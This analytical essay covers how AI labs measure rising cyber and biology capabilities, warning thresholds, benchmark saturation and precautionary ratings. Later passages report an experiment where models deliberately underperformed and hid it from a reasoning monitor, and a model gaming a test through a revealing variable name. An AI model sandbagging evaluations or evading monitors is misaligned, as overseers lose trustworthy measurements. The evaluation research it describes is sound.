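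Results changed most abruptly on Zero Energy, a simulated network (or "cyber range") that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built with stronger security than its earlier ones and, unusually, without planting a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

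GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so we can be 95% confident that its true success rate on this range is at least 78%. Real networks could be harder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start, that no security team was watching and that AISI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, which suggests that an attacker with access to a copy without those safeguards could afford many attempts.

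Part of the abruptness comes from counting only complete attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model has the same independent chance of succeeding at each:

| Chance at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

In an attack with 32 equally difficult steps, a model whose success rate at each step rises from 90% to 99% is only a little better at any one step, but it completes the whole attack about 21 times as often. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, although they are not equally difficult. AISI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, averaged 22 and completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. A newer version then finished in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

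The average number of steps completed rose before the first complete attack, so tracking it gives earlier warning. The number of complete attacks is more closely tied to harm, because a criminal who gets through 30 of 32 steps may gain nothing. A company needs both measures. If it publishes only the number of complete attacks, outsiders will see a sudden jump in capability after its staff have seen gradual progress.

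On other cyber tests, the improvement was large but partial. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on FrontierCyber rose from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard, but neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges. The measured improvement therefore depends on the difficulty of the challenges used, ranging from 4.5-fold on Easy to none on Elite.

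These results also bear on whether "Critical" was the right rating. OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts saw two. In their tests, Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a version of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Two targets are not "many", so OpenAI had to judge how far the result would extend to other systems. It was probably right to assume that it would, but another company could have kept Astra at High on the same evidence.

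In biology, the evidence for a change between the two models is weak, so an unchanged rating is fairly accurate. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, found that Astra scored slightly lower than Sol on a test about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%). Astra did better at reproducing biological AI models from published papers, reaching 83% of the published performance against Sol's 69%.

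### Early warnings, retesting and extra levels

Companies that use levels can set a warning threshold below each one. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The tests had to give a warning at least a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model reached the dangerous level. Because this margin was larger than the gap between tests, a test should have given a warning before a model became dangerous.

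In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The framework also uses alert thresholds. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for the first cyber level, although the company judged that the model had not reached the level itself. Reporting both results gave readers more information than a rating of "not reached" alone.

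The right margin depends on how fast the ability grows and how long the company needs to respond:

margin = 2^((months between tests + months to prepare safeguards) ÷ doubling time in months)

Suppose a company tests every three months and needs six months to prepare safeguards. If the ability doubles every eight months, it can grow by a factor of 2^(9/8), or about 2.2, over those nine months, so the warning line should be at about 46% of the threshold.

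The doubling time is hard to estimate. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks, in hours of expert work, that models can complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months. Three months later, AISI cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection. At 4.7 months, models would use up the company's 2.2-fold margin in 5.3 months instead of nine. If a model crossed the warning line just after one test, the company would find out at the next test, with a little over two months left to prepare safeguards that take six.

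A company can also add levels. The rating in the opening example would change every 20 months if each new level marked a tenfold rise in risk, and every six months if each marked a doubling. However, measurement errors could easily move a model up or down a level if levels were only a doubling apart, and levels are useful only if they are further apart than the typical error.

OpenAI removed rating levels in 2025, which made its ratings less informative about progress. From April 2025 until February 2026, "below High" in cybersecurity covered both models that could barely attack anything and models just short of High. But the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in amounts to an extra level between High and Critical. Constantin reports that for reinforcement learning, this monitoring applies to models at least as capable as Sol and requires about 20% extra computing.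 Because the threshold is an existing model instead of a description, staff can run the same tests on Sol and a new model and compare the results directly.

The easiest way to show gradual change within a level is to publish how close a model is to the next one. The Astra card does this for biology. For the virus-shell test, OpenAI chose a score of 0.600 as a sign of Critical ability. A simple specialised program scores 0.288 and Astra scores 0.528, so Astra has covered 77% of the distance between that program's score and the threshold. Astra is further from the threshold on two other tests. It scores 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 for predicting the effects of mutations on a human protein, and 0.45 against 0.75 for predicting which animal cells certain coronaviruses can enter. These figures are more informative than the phrase "on the cusp", but they are limited because OpenAI set the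 thresholds by consulting experts and calls them preliminary, and because scores may not rise at an even pace.

### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

A company can also act before it knows whether a model has reached a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. These included filters that block help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model.

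The evidence included a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card, participants with only the internet scored an average of 25%, and those who could also use Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. The trial tested only the plans, so it could not show whether the model would help someone acquire a weapon. Anthropic could have spent months on laboratory studies to find out. Instead, it released the model with the safeguards, which avoided both the delay and the risk of wrongly deciding they were unnecessary.

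Other companies changed their ratings at different points. Opus 4 scores 143 on Epoch's index, lower than the 147 of o3, which OpenAI had released a month earlier and rated below High. Since the index doesn't measure biological skill, this doesn't prove that either company made a mistake, but it shows that the date on which a rating changes depends on the company's caution as well as on the model.

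Precaution makes ratings less useful for following progress. OpenAI still describes its High rating for biology as precautionary, and the Astra card says that laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". If such a study found that novices could make a dangerous virus with Astra's help, the rating would stay at High, so the series of ratings would not show even a finding this important.

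### When the measurements stop working

Scores can track gradual change only if the test still separates better models from worse ones. Once models solve nearly every task, the benchmark is saturated and the score stops rising, even if the ability keeps improving. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, even at its lowest reasoning-effort setting. OpenAI has retired the capture-the-flag exercises on which GPT-4o scored 1%, and it is considering retiring two of its four tests for High ability in biology.

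Saturation limits SaferAI's risk models in the same way. The experts' estimates form a curve of risk against benchmark score, which a company can use to estimate the risk of a new AI model without assembling another panel. But the curve ends at an AI that solves every task in Cybench and BountyBench. AI models that solve them all would get the same estimate, just as they could get the same label, even if one was far more dangerous than the others.

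Estimated risk can also rise steeply with the score on one benchmark and barely change with the score on another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a perfect score on Cybench raises the estimated risk by 10% and a perfect score on BountyBench triples it. A company that tracked only Cybench would report little change in risk even if a rising BountyBench score had greatly increased the estimate. A company should check how much the risk estimate changes with a benchmark's score before using that benchmark to track risk.

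An estimate may rise by less across the full range of AI capability than its own uncertainty. For ransomware against small firms, the simulated experts' most likely figure less than doubled between 2025 AI and an AI that solved everything, but the 90% range for 2025 AI alone spans a factor of about 190.

Developers can replace a saturated test, but the new test has no old scores for comparison, so OpenAI ran both Sol and Astra on the same new tests. Epoch's index does something similar on a larger scale. It can compare models that were never run on the same test by linking benchmarks that have some models in common. These links are imperfect. Sol scored 161 in Epoch's data from 1 September and 162 in Lee's comparison with Astra, so anyone following the trend should recalculate the older scores too.

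A score can also rise without an improvement in the capability being tested. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to attack the flaw it had been given, then used a different, published flaw from its training data. OpenAI suspected that knowledge of old flaws had inflated the results, so it built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this version and found two unknown flaws. In a biology test, early versions of the model worked out how many correct answers there were from a variable whose name included "single_true", so a sudden rise in the score could have come from better use of that clue.

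Refusals lower a model's score when they are counted as wrong answers. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% of questions correctly, below the threshold of 80%. It had declined to answer many of the others, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is between the two. OpenAI uses the higher one, which is cautious, but it warns that some large jumps in its reported scores come mostly from safety training that makes the model refuse more often. Testing a version without that training would make scores easier to compare over time.

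Deliberate underperformance would be harder to correct for. OpenAI told Sol and Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from 85% to 69%. When they were also told to hide this from a monitor that read their reasoning, the monitor still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it underperforms unprompted. But if a model did, its scores could stay flat despite a real gain of 16 points.

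Experts' judgements also go out of date. Murray and colleagues describe their curves as "static", meaning that a given score always corresponds to the same risk, even after attackers and defenders have changed their methods. If a company replaced its experts while updating the curve, it could not tell whether the estimates had changed because the risk had changed or only because the new experts had different opinions.

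### Small steps and a shifting baseline

Many small increases can add up without any of them looking important. Between December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI released five models with these scores on Epoch's index:

| Model | Score | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 151.7–155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 154.6–158.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 |
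| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

Each model's range overlaps with the previous model's, so a reviewer who compared only consecutive models might have concluded every time that there was no clear improvement. But the ranges for GPT-5.2 and Sol do not overlap. Small increases in risk can accumulate in the same way. If each of ten releases carries 20% more expected harm than the one before, a company could reasonably call every step minor, although together they multiply the harm by 6.2.

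The problem is worse when the threshold refers to what is already available, as Amazon's does. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading models in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. If risk doubles every six months, the smaller gap makes a leading model 1.6 to 2.2 times as dangerous as the best open-weight one, rather than 2 to 3.2 times.

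Uplift measured against free models would therefore shrink even as the total danger kept doubling. But the gap may widen again. AISI cautions that the finding cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Measured against a fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools in OpenAI's framework, ten successive 20% increases show up as a roughly sixfold rise, however the company divides them between releases. But what an attacker could have done with 2021 tools becomes harder to estimate over time, because fewer people still work that way. A company could compare every release with both the 2021 tools and free models. The first comparison would track how much danger AI has added in total, and the second would show how much of that danger the company could still prevent.
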